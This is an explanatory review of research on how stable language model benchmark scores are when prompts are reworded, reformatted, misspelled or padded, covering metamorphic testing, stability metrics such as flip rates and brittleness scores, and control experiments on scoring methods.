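# Robustness of language model behaviour to rewording, reordering and noisy context

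## What it means for a model's answers to be stable, and how stability is scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use it by giving it a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers: the instructions, the question, and any examples or documents. The same question can be put in many forms, and a model that gets it right in one form may get it wrong in another. A model's answers are stable, or robust, to the extent that they stay the same when the prompt changes only in ways that should not matter.

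Most published scores give little information about stability, because testers usually try each question in a single form. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues found in *State of What Art?* that MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, three of the best-known benchmarks (public test sets on which developers compare models), supply one set of instructions per task.

A benchmark is a set of items, each a question or small task. The tester puts each item into a template, the fixed wording and layout around it. Many templates contain few-shot examples, solved cases that come before the question and show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. The model writes its answer by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and picking one. The sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token, although Cho,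 Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, note that some systems still choose at random between tokens with equal scores.

Testers also grade answers in different ways. In log-likelihood scoring, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. When the model writes its own answer, the tester may check for an exact match with the reference answer or give it to a judge, a language model that grades other models' output.

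Suppose a model is asked, "The train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The correct answer is 16:15. A tester can reword the question ("If I catch the 14:40 and the ride lasts 95 minutes, what time do I get in?"), give the length of the trip before the departure time, or add text, such as a remark that the train has eight carriages and a café. All three changes are meaning-preserving, because the correct answer and the information needed to reach it stay the same. Longer prompts contain more that can be reordered, such as the options of a multiple-choice item, the few-shot examples or a stack of documents.

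A careful study makes one change at a time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions but kept the answer options in their original order, so a change in order could not explain a fall in the score.

### Where the method comes from

Software engineers worked out the logic of these tests long before language models existed, to check programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, a tester can't easily confirm that the path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can therefore swap the ends and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault,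 even if the tester doesn't know the true distance. Testers can check a program that solves systems of equations in a similar way, because swapping two of the equations must not change the solution.

Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Cho and colleagues write it as R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)), which means that if the two inputs stand in the relation R_i, the two outputs must stand in the relation R_o. For rewording, R_i is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_o is "the answers are equal".

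Because the check needs no answer key, it is easy to apply, but it cannot distinguish a model that is reliably right from one that is reliably wrong. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 of these tests on three models, using data with known correct answers. In roughly 27% of the tests, the model satisfied the relation even though its answer to the original input was wrong. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, a fault that checking only the original answer against an answer key would miss.

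*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into mainstream language research with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. It uses two kinds of test from metamorphic testing. In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should not change the output, such as adding a typo or changing the city name in a customer's complaint. In a directional test, the tester makes an edit that should move the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, if someone adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, a sentiment program should not rate the tweet as more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6% of the tests that added such a negative phrase.

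### When the answer ought to change

Directional tests matter because a model could pass every invariance test by ignoring most of what it reads. Suppose the text added to the train question is a notice that the 14:40 will leave twenty minutes late. The right answer is then 16:35, and a model that still answers 16:15 is stable but wrong. Suppose instead that another passenger claims the trip takes 80 minutes. A careful reader would ask which source is better placed to know, and might reply that the two disagree. There is no general rule for whether conflicting evidence should change an answer.

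Swapping the names in a question also changes its meaning in some cases but not others. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" ask the same thing, but "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" are different questions. Ribeiro and colleagues tested pairs of both kinds on RoBERTa, an early language model that developers had fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions. It got every pair wrong, judging the first kind to be different questions and the second kind to be duplicates. The model was therefore too sensitive to order in some cases and not sensitive enough in others. A single word can also change what a question is about. Eating before 10pm and eating after 10pm are different topics, and so are a photographer and an accredited photographer.

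Changes in tone and emphasis are harder to judge, because whether they should affect the answer depends on the task. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers, and some of them expect different effects from the same kind of change. Putting words of a question into capitals should leave the answer unchanged, but putting the nouns and adjectives of a review into capitals should make its sentiment stronger, as should replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark. The capitals failed to have that effect in 21% of the tests. Similarly, replacing "tallest" with "highest" is harmless in a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may well justify a higher sentiment score.

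Whether an edit is harmless therefore depends on the task, and a changed answer is an error only if a careful human doing the same task would have given the same answer to both the original and the edited prompt.

### Who decides that the meaning is the same

Someone has to check that each edit preserved the meaning. Otherwise the tester will count the model as unstable when its answer changed because the question did. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite task instructions, then checked the results by hand. About 90% of the rewrites were sound for a benchmark of simple word tasks and about 84% for a set of harder reasoning tasks, and they discarded the rest.

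Checking every paraphrase by hand is slow, so later researchers mostly leave the checking to models and audit a sample. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, asked GPT-4.1-mini whether each remaining pair meant the same, and then used another model to confirm that each question followed from the other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this procedure in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. For *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompts, three experts and a judge model rated samples of the edits, with a raw agreement of 0.94. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used a stricter rule. Two judges rated whether each rewrite was equivalent to the original, kept the constraints of the task, used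 natural English and really changed the wording, and a single rejection from either judge excluded it.

Judge models also make mistakes. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a catalogue of 68 edits, most meant to preserve meaning, and uses a Llama model to judge whether they do. The model accepted all the layout changes but only 74% of the word-level edits, such as typos and synonyms, and it often judged that adding a persona or a note of urgency changed the message. It also wrongly accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran used only six source texts, so the percentages are rough.

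Flawed edits account for some of the instability that tests report. Three researchers on Cho's team read 967 of the failures their software had reported and accepted 62% as real faults. The most common false alarms came from edits that changed the input too much or too little, as when an automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". Faghih and colleagues tightened their filter on a set of school mathematics problems by requiring GPT-5 to agree as well. This made little difference for weak models such as Llama 3 8B, which departed from its original result on 13.1% of problems, down from 13.7%. For GPT-4.1-mini the share fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings survive, which seems right for the overall pattern, although flawed paraphrases could explain a larger part of the remaining instability in more stable models.

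### Measuring stability

Suppose a model answers 100 items under two wordings and gets 80 right each time. It gets 70 items right under both wordings, 10 right only under the first, 10 right only under the second, and 10 wrong under both. Accuracy is unchanged, but correctness changes on 20 items. Common measures of stability give very different scores for this result.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
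|---|---|---|
| Spread | best score minus worst score across versions of the prompt | 0 points |
| Standard deviation across templates | typical distance of a template's score from the average | 0 points |
| Flip rate | share of items on which the answer differs between two versions | at least 20% |
| Worst-case score, by template | lowest score under any one version | 80% |
| Worst-case score, by item | share of items right under every version | 70% |
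| Best case, by item | share of items right under at least one version | 90% |

The flip rate is "at least" 20% because the model may have given two different wrong answers to some of the 10 items it missed both times. If it did so on all of them, the rate is 30%. Papers also do not all count the same thing as a flip. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of mathematics problems with altered names and number formats, counts only items that the model got right in the original and wrong in the variant, which gives 10 flips in the example. Other papers divide those flips by the 80 items that were right to begin with, which gives 12.5%. Comparing flip rates from two papers therefore requires checking their definitions first.

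Offsetting gains and losses of this kind occur in real tests. Faghih and colleagues gave Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, several wordings of each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when they took its most frequent result across all the wordings, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions. The graders labelled answers correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of that 23% is movement between a wrong answer and no answer, and the figure overstates how often correctness changed. In an unfinished study that used log-likelihood scoring on school science questions, Tran reports that swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" barely changed each model's accuracy but changed around fifty answers per model.

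Some of these changes would have happened even if the input had stayed the same. Cho and colleagues took about 99,000 tests that a model had failed once and ran them nine more times with the same inputs. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and more than a third failed in half of the runs or fewer. They do not regard this as a major concern, but a flip seen in a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence about that item. Measuring the effect of a targeted edit also requires a paraphrase baseline, which is the amount of change that harmless rewording causes by itself.

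Spread is easy to understand and easy to inflate. Five templates that score 70, 78, 80, 81 and 81 have a spread of 11 points, nearly all of it due to one template, and a standard deviation of about 4. Adding templates can only widen the spread. The per-item measures have the same defect, because each extra wording is another chance to fail "right under every version" and another chance to pass "right under at least one". Faghih and colleagues treat the latter as a sign of knowledge that the model has but does not reliably reach, on the ground that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model must write out its answer. That argument does not carry over to multiple choice. A model that guessed blindly and independently among four options would hit the right one at least once in eight wordings about 90% of the time. (The brittleness score, which splits the variance in correctness between items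 and wordings, is a different kind of measure.)

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on its purpose. The top score matters to a developer who will build one fixed template into a product, because they can search for the best one. Someone reporting on a new model's general performance should give the average over many templates. They also propose measuring how many standard deviations the score on the benchmark's own template lies from that average, which shows whether the official wording gave a model an unusually high score. If users will phrase things their own way and mistakes are serious, the worst-case score by item seems more relevant.

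Many benchmark readers only want to know which model is better, so they care whether rewording changes the ranking. Rank correlation measures this. Kendall's tau compares two templates by checking whether they put each pair of models in the same order. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. If one template ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, two pairs agree and one does not, so tau is 1/3. Kendall's W extends the idea to many templates. For m templates and n models, W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total. W runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same ranking every time).

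Mizrahi and colleagues calculated W and tau over large sets of reworded instructions. On ten simple word tasks, W lay between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found two valid wordings with a negative tau, meaning that the wordings put more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order. One model, T0pp, came first of eleven under one wording and ninth under another. These pairs of wordings are the most extreme of many, and each score rests on only 100 items, so models of nearly equal ability would often swap ranks by chance. The values of W are harder to attribute to a few odd templates because they cover every wording, although near-ties between models lower them too.

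## Benchmarks rerun with reworded, reformatted and misspelled prompts

The most direct test of stability is to edit an existing benchmark's prompts and run the models again. The answer key stays valid, and readers can compare the new scores with the old ones.

Some of the largest reported effects come from changes in layout. In the FormatSpread study (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed features such as capitals, spaces and the characters that separate parts of the prompt. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, report that scores in that study varied by up to 76 points on tasks from the SuperNatural-Instructions collection. That is the most extreme case, so an ordinary change in layout may have a much smaller effect.

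Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million answers from 20 models. Ten were simple word tasks from the LMENTRY benchmark, and the rest were harder tasks from BIG-bench. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote roughly 200 versions of each instruction. For the other 14, they used 7 to 12 wordings per task that people had written after the models' training, so the models could not have seen them. The choice of wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks with automatic rewrites and on 7 of the 14 with human ones, though a difference is harder to detect with so few wordings per task.

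Some very small edits changed scores a lot. Changing "include" to "have" in the instruction "Write a word that does not include the letter" lowered Falcon-7B's score from 81% to 19%. On a similar instruction, replacing a full stop with a colon raised Nous-Hermes from 4% to 65%. There are only 26 letters to ask about, and the published scores for this task all fit 26 items, so Falcon-7B probably went from 21 correct answers to 5. That drop is still far too large to be chance, though Mizrahi and colleagues picked these pairs for their striking differences.

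The same edit could also help one model and hurt another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's average score by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. The choice of wording can therefore favour one model over another. On the original instructions, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average in seven of the ten word tasks.

Rankings were steadier on harder tasks. Kendall's W was between 0.63 and 0.87 on the 15 reasoning tasks with automatic rewrites, but never exceeded 0.54 on the word tasks. Most of the models in this study were small and date from 2023 or earlier, so later researchers had to test whether newer ones behave the same way.

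### One character between the examples

Few-shot examples need a separator, usually a line break. Su and colleagues tried 30 characters as the separator, including "#", "&" and "?", and changed nothing else. The table gives the resulting scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge.

| Model | Best score | Worst score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
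| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% | 8.8 |

The spreads run from 16 to 46 points, and Su and colleagues could put any of the models they ranked in first place by choosing the character. The standard deviations are much smaller because a few characters account for much of the spread. GPT-4o's 46-point spread depends on the question mark, which alone accounts for more than half of the variance across the 30 scores. Without it, the mean would be about 70.5% and the standard deviation just under 6 points. Llama-3.1-8B's outlier is a high score. The model does well with the ordinary line break and badly with most other characters, so a tester who replaced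 the line break would lose about 12 points on average.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spread was 2 to 10 points. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it was 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the larger model was no more consistent.

Su and colleagues then added a line to the prompt that named the separator. Qwen's mean on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-70B's mean on CommonsenseQA rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. The first scores evidently understated the models' ability, seemingly in part because the models had trouble detecting where one example ended and the next began. A test in which the model looks up an entry in a small dictionary supports this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B scored anywhere from 0% to 95% on that test depending on the separator, and it gave the relevant entry more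 weight when line breaks divided the examples than when spaces did.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) asked whether models depend more on word choice or on grammar. They tested 23 models with between 0.3 billion and 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used three benchmarks without few-shot examples: MMLU; SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage; and AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with free-text answers and a maximum of 50 points per case. A Llama model produced two reworded versions of each benchmark. In one, it replaced words with synonyms. In the other, it kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive, wherever a grammar program had found the change possible.

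Synonyms lowered scores more than new sentence structures did. On MMLU, the average model lost 7.7 points with synonyms and 1.6 with new sentence structures. The difference was smaller on SQuAD (3.4 points against 2.7, with partial credit for overlapping words) and on AMEGA (1.25 points against 0.54, out of 50). Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language.

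Their own example gives a reason for doubt. In an MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, and a psychology student might also struggle to recognise them in the new form. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep technical terms but report no human check that it did.

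A comparison with *Brittlebench* strengthens the doubt. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues swapped in synonyms. *Brittlebench* had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions and had people rate the paraphrases. When the paraphrase changed the vocabulary, the same model lost an average of 0.8 points across six benchmarks, including MMLU. The sets of benchmarks differ, but synonyms that spoiled technical terms could well account for much of the gap.

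On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and loss. Much of this is a floor effect. The smallest model scored 13.3% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Every model that started above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and Qwen3-4B lost slightly more than Qwen3-235B. On SQuAD and AMEGA the correlation was negative, so larger models tended to be more stable.

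### The same questions, item by item

Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. Results on individual questions varied much more. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by 0.1 points when they used its most frequent result for each question across all the wordings, but that result differed from the original one on 14% of questions. At least two wordings produced different results on 30% of questions.

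As on TruthfulQA, some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer, and for Qwen-3 1.7B nearly all of them are. The model changed its result on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, but it was right on only 1.1% in their original wording and 0.6% when scored by its most frequent result. Changes to or from a correct answer can therefore account for at most 1.7 of the 21.8 points. The other changes are still inconsistency, but they leave a user who wants a correct fact no worse off.

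The mathematics results are cleaner because an answer is either right or wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the most frequent result differed from the original on 3.1% of problems for GPT-4.1 and 17.7% for Qwen-3 0.6B. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were more consistent, and letting a model reason at length before answering made it more accurate and more consistent.

The drop in GSM8K scores looks like the result of flaws in the paraphrases. All 13 models scored between 3.3 and 6.4 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, although their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. If about one paraphrase in twenty had lost a number or a condition, every model's score would fall by a similar amount. Human checkers disagreed with the filter 2 to 8% of the time, which roughly matches that rate. Taking the most frequent result from each set of paraphrases removes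 most of the loss (GPT-4.1 scores 94.0% on the originals, 89.7% on the average paraphrase and 93.6% on the most frequent result), as expected if only a few paraphrases in each set are bad. The most frequent result is therefore the better guide here, and counting every question with any disagreement probably overstates how unstable strong models are.

### Typos, padding and personas

*Brittlebench*, by a team at Meta and two universities, applies the widest range of edits. In its October 2026 revision the researchers ran six multiple-choice benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. The 15 edits fall into four groups:

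- **Word-level edits** add typos, delete small words such as "of", put spaces around punctuation, scatter runs of spaces through the text, merge words or split them.
- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation** adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing** changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

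Some settings are severe. Each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo, and each character has a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten extra spaces. A judge model examined 2,400 prompts with typos, deleted words, merges or splits, and found only five in which the edit failed to preserve the meaning. In one of them, a split damaged the phrase "greater than". The researchers left the extra spaces out of this check because they treated them as formatting. They also did not measure how well people answer the edited questions, so a prompt that passes the check may still be much harder to read.

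For each group of edits, *Brittlebench* reports the loss from the most harmful edit as the "drop". The table also shows the average loss over all edits in the group, calculated from the published scores for each edit. All values are percentage points over the six benchmarks, and a negative value is a gain.

| Group | Claude Opus 4.5, worst edit | Claude Opus 4.5, average edit | GPT-5, worst edit | GPT-5, average edit |
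|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level (6 edits) | 6.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Padding (3) | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Augmentation (3) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrasing (3) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Taking the worst edit in each group overstates the harm, because the lowest score may be low partly by chance. If no edit had any effect and the scores differed only by chance, the worst of three would still be about 0.85 standard deviations below the true score on average, and the worst of six about 1.3. The groups are also hard to compare, since the word-level group has twice as many edits as the others. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so they could not measure the chance variation and subtract it.

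The main differences are still too large to dismiss. The runs of spaces lowered Claude's scores the most, followed by deleted words (4.6 points) and typos (4.3 points), while paraphrases made almost no difference. The losses also vary by benchmark, and typos lowered Claude's MMLU score by only about 2 points.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. The model ran with minimal thinking, a setting that allows very little reasoning before the answer, so the results may not hold when it reasons more. The three padding runs scored within a point of the unedited prompts, which suggests that chance variation in the average is small. But each of the other 12 edits lowered the score by at least 3.5 points. Adding a persona, which leaves the question unchanged, lowered it by 4.0 points, more than adding spaces around punctuation and nearly as much as a full paraphrase. It is unclear why such different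 edits had roughly the same effect.

Padding hurt the open-weight models most. Quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9% and Qwen-3 8B's from 78.5% to 62.0%. The Llama drop is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 21%. None of these models lost more than about a point on paraphrases, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored slightly higher. The researchers suggest that a paraphrase by GPT-4o may standardise the language, making a question easier.

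Combining edits generally lowered scores further. Some pairs of edits lowered Qwen-3 8B's MMLU score by up to about 45%, and the result depended on which edit came first. Reasoning step by step helped only a little. Over three word-level edits, Claude lost 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned.

Results were more erratic on tasks other than multiple choice. Word-level edits lowered Qwen-3 32B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37% to 1%, because the model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run. Names in a program have to match exactly, so splitting one is not a harmless edit for that task.

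### The brittleness score

*Brittlebench* also gives each model a brittleness score, which measures how much of the variation in its results comes from the prompt edits rather than from differences in question difficulty.

Record each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of prompt versions on which the model gets item i right, and let p be the average of the pᵢ over all items. A quantity that is 1 with frequency p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), so that is the total variance. For the same reason, the variance within item i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the within-item part of the total is the average of this over all items:

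within-item part = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p − average of pᵢ²

Subtracting the within-item part from the total variance, p − p², leaves the average of pᵢ² minus p². This is the variance of the pᵢ, which measures the variation between easy and hard items. The brittleness score is the within-item part divided by the total.

If a model gets four items right on 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% of versions, the average proportion correct is 0.625 and the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the third item's result varies between versions. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.0625 over the four items. The score is 0.0625 / 0.234, or 27%.

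If a model always gets nine of ten items right and gets the tenth right half the time, p is 0.95 and the total variance is 0.0475. The within-item part is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, so the score is 0.025 / 0.0475, or 53%. The score has roughly doubled, although only one item in ten ever changes between right and wrong.

This happens because the denominator is the total variance, which is small for a model that gets nearly everything right, so a single unstable item can supply most of it. Two versions drawn at random disagree on item i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the expected share of items whose correctness differs between them is twice the within-item part of the variance. That share is 12.5% in the first example and 5% in the second, so the model with the higher score changes its results less than half as often. A brittleness score of 50% means that correctness differs on about 23% of items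 if the model is right 65% of the time, but on fewer than 5% if it is right 95% of the time.

*Brittlebench* reports a score of roughly half for most of the open-weight models and above about 25% for Claude and GPT-5. These are upper limits on the effect of the edits, because with a single run per prompt the within-item part also includes sampling noise. However, the score misses some changes, because it doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another. Harsher edits would raise every score, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set of edits.

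The researchers calculate the same score for each benchmark by pooling the models. On MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more than half of the variance was within items. They attribute this to saturation: the models now know the material about equally well and differ mainly in how they cope with noise. That is plausible for MMLU, but guessing may better explain the GPQA result. If a model guesses afresh on each version of every item, all the pᵢ are close to 25%. Almost no variance then lies between items and the score approaches 100%, so a high score can come from a test that is too hard as well as from one that is too easy.

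### How far the rankings move

In *Brittlebench*, a single edit to the prompt changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours as a change. *Brittlebench* also reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94, and three separate swaps give 0.83. Without few-shot examples, most edits produced average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, so the typical change was a few swaps between neighbours. Padding with quotation marks (0.67) or line breaks (0.63) disturbed the ranking more. With few-shot examples, most correlations were above 0.9. There is no figure for how often the ranking changes when the same prompts are run twice, so some of the 63% may be due to chance.

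Kostić and colleagues found that rankings changed even less on MMLU. Across 23 models, Kendall's tau between the original and edited rankings was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure, even though the synonyms lowered scores by nearly 8 points on average. On SQuAD and AMEGA, tau was between 0.87 and 0.93, and a few models moved several places. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD after the changes in sentence structure. Faghih and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on the original wording closely tracked average accuracy on the paraphrases, so the original wording is a fair basis for comparing models overall. They also cite *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* as a case in which paraphrasing lowered scores considerably but left the rankings mostly intact.

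Mizrahi and colleagues' word tasks, where rewording could reverse the models' ranking, therefore look like the exception, perhaps because the models were older and the samples small. On large benchmarks, rewording often eliminates a gap of a point or two between two models, but usually not a wide one.

### What a rerun leaves open

These studies show that a published score depends on the prompt as well as the model, and that changing the prompt can lower the score by several points even for the leading models of late 2025. They are much weaker evidence about why the score fell. The model may have misunderstood the edited question, or it may have known the answer but given it in a form that the grading software did not recognise.

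Several of the results above suggest the second possibility. When *Brittlebench* combined few-shot examples with quotation-mark padding, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% on multiple-choice questions, although guessing would score 20 to 25% on most of them. A model that only misread the questions should not do so much worse than chance, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable to the software.

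The same model's scores on unedited prompts also differ between studies by more than most edits change them. Qwen-3 32B solved 94% of the GSM8K problems that Faghih and colleagues gave it and 65% of those in *Brittlebench*. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.8% on MMLU for Kostić and colleagues, but at most 52.0% with any of the 30 separators that Su and colleagues tested. Su and colleagues deliberately kept their set-up simple and did not aim for the best possible scores.

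*Brittlebench* gives Claude's average on the unedited questions as 78.6% in its main results but 92.0% in its analysis of step-by-step reasoning, where the figure covers answers given without such reasoning. That analysis pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight, and left out those where the software could not extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results and 2.8 in the reasoning analysis. The weighting and the exclusions may each explain part of these differences, but their effects cannot be separated using the published figures. That requires keeping the model's answers and grading them again by another method, such as with a judge model.

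## Control experiments that separate wording effects from scoring errors and chance

A score can fall after a harmless edit to a prompt because of grading errors or chance, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Researchers have tried to rule out these explanations with control experiments that change the scoring but keep the prompts, repeat a prompt unchanged, or compare one edit with another of the same size.

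### The case against the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that crude scoring causes much of the sensitivity that earlier researchers attributed to the models. Relabelling the options from "A:" to "(1)" could completely reverse the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge. This change is unlikely to make a model less knowledgeable, because developers train current models on instructions in many phrasings.

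Hua and colleagues tested seven models: four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used GPT-4o to write 12 templates that varied the wording of the instruction, the labels of the options and the way of asking for an answer, but kept the question the same. They then scored the models twice, once with each benchmark's conventional method and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

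The largest difference was on ARC-Challenge. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost identical figures.

Rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, using the same models in both columns.

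| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Models | Correlation, conventional | Correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | log-likelihood | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | log-likelihood | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | log-likelihood | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | word overlap | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | algebraic matching | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

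With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8, so a value of 0.92 means that most pairs of templates gave the same ranking. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking still changed considerably. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 on that benchmark, but that figure includes the three proprietary models, which log-likelihood scoring did not cover.

On MATH, the conventional software simplifies each expression and checks whether it equals the reference answer, so it can accept 0.5 for 1/2. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's. A tester therefore doesn't always need a judge if the software recognises equivalent answers.

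The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret than they look, because the two columns differ in more than the grading. The judge grades a written reply, but log-likelihood scoring compares probabilities without the model writing anything. So when Gemma-2 scored 25% under log-likelihood scoring, about what guessing would achieve, the software had not overlooked a correct reply. Asking the model to write its answer recovered knowledge that comparing probabilities had missed. That is still a strong reason to distrust log-likelihood scores for models trained to hold conversations. NarrativeQA is better evidence that graders misjudge written answers, because the conventional method there also scored what the model wrote.

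### Stable averages and unstable items

Hua and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's. For each of six benchmarks (the five above and SimpleQA), they used one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, a total of 600 answers per benchmark. The people mostly agreed with the judge. Correctness was identical across all 12 templates on 73% of the questions overall. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

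On more than a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those in GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether the model was right, although Hua and colleagues take the figures above as confirmation that templates have minimal impact. People had graded these answers by meaning, so rigid answer matching cannot have caused the changes.

The unstable questions are compatible with the tiny standard deviation in accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Suppose the model's result never changes on 860 of 1,000 questions, and it gets each of the other 140 right on ten of twelve templates. If the results on those 140 vary independently, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of √(140 × 10/12 × 2/12), or about 4.4. That is 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured. Average accuracy should therefore be very stable when the results on many questions change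 in unrelated ways.

Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict standard, because a single failure breaks it. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, written κ, which allows an estimate of how often two templates disagree. If a fraction p of all answers is right, and the right answers fall at random among the questions, two templates will disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. Kappa is 1 minus the actual disagreement divided by that figure, so:

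disagreement = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

On ARC-Challenge, κ is 0.77 and the model answers about 90% of questions correctly, so two templates disagree on roughly 4% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, κ is 0.67, and they disagree on at most 16%. These are small samples. With 50 questions, the 95% interval around 52% runs from about 38% to 66%.

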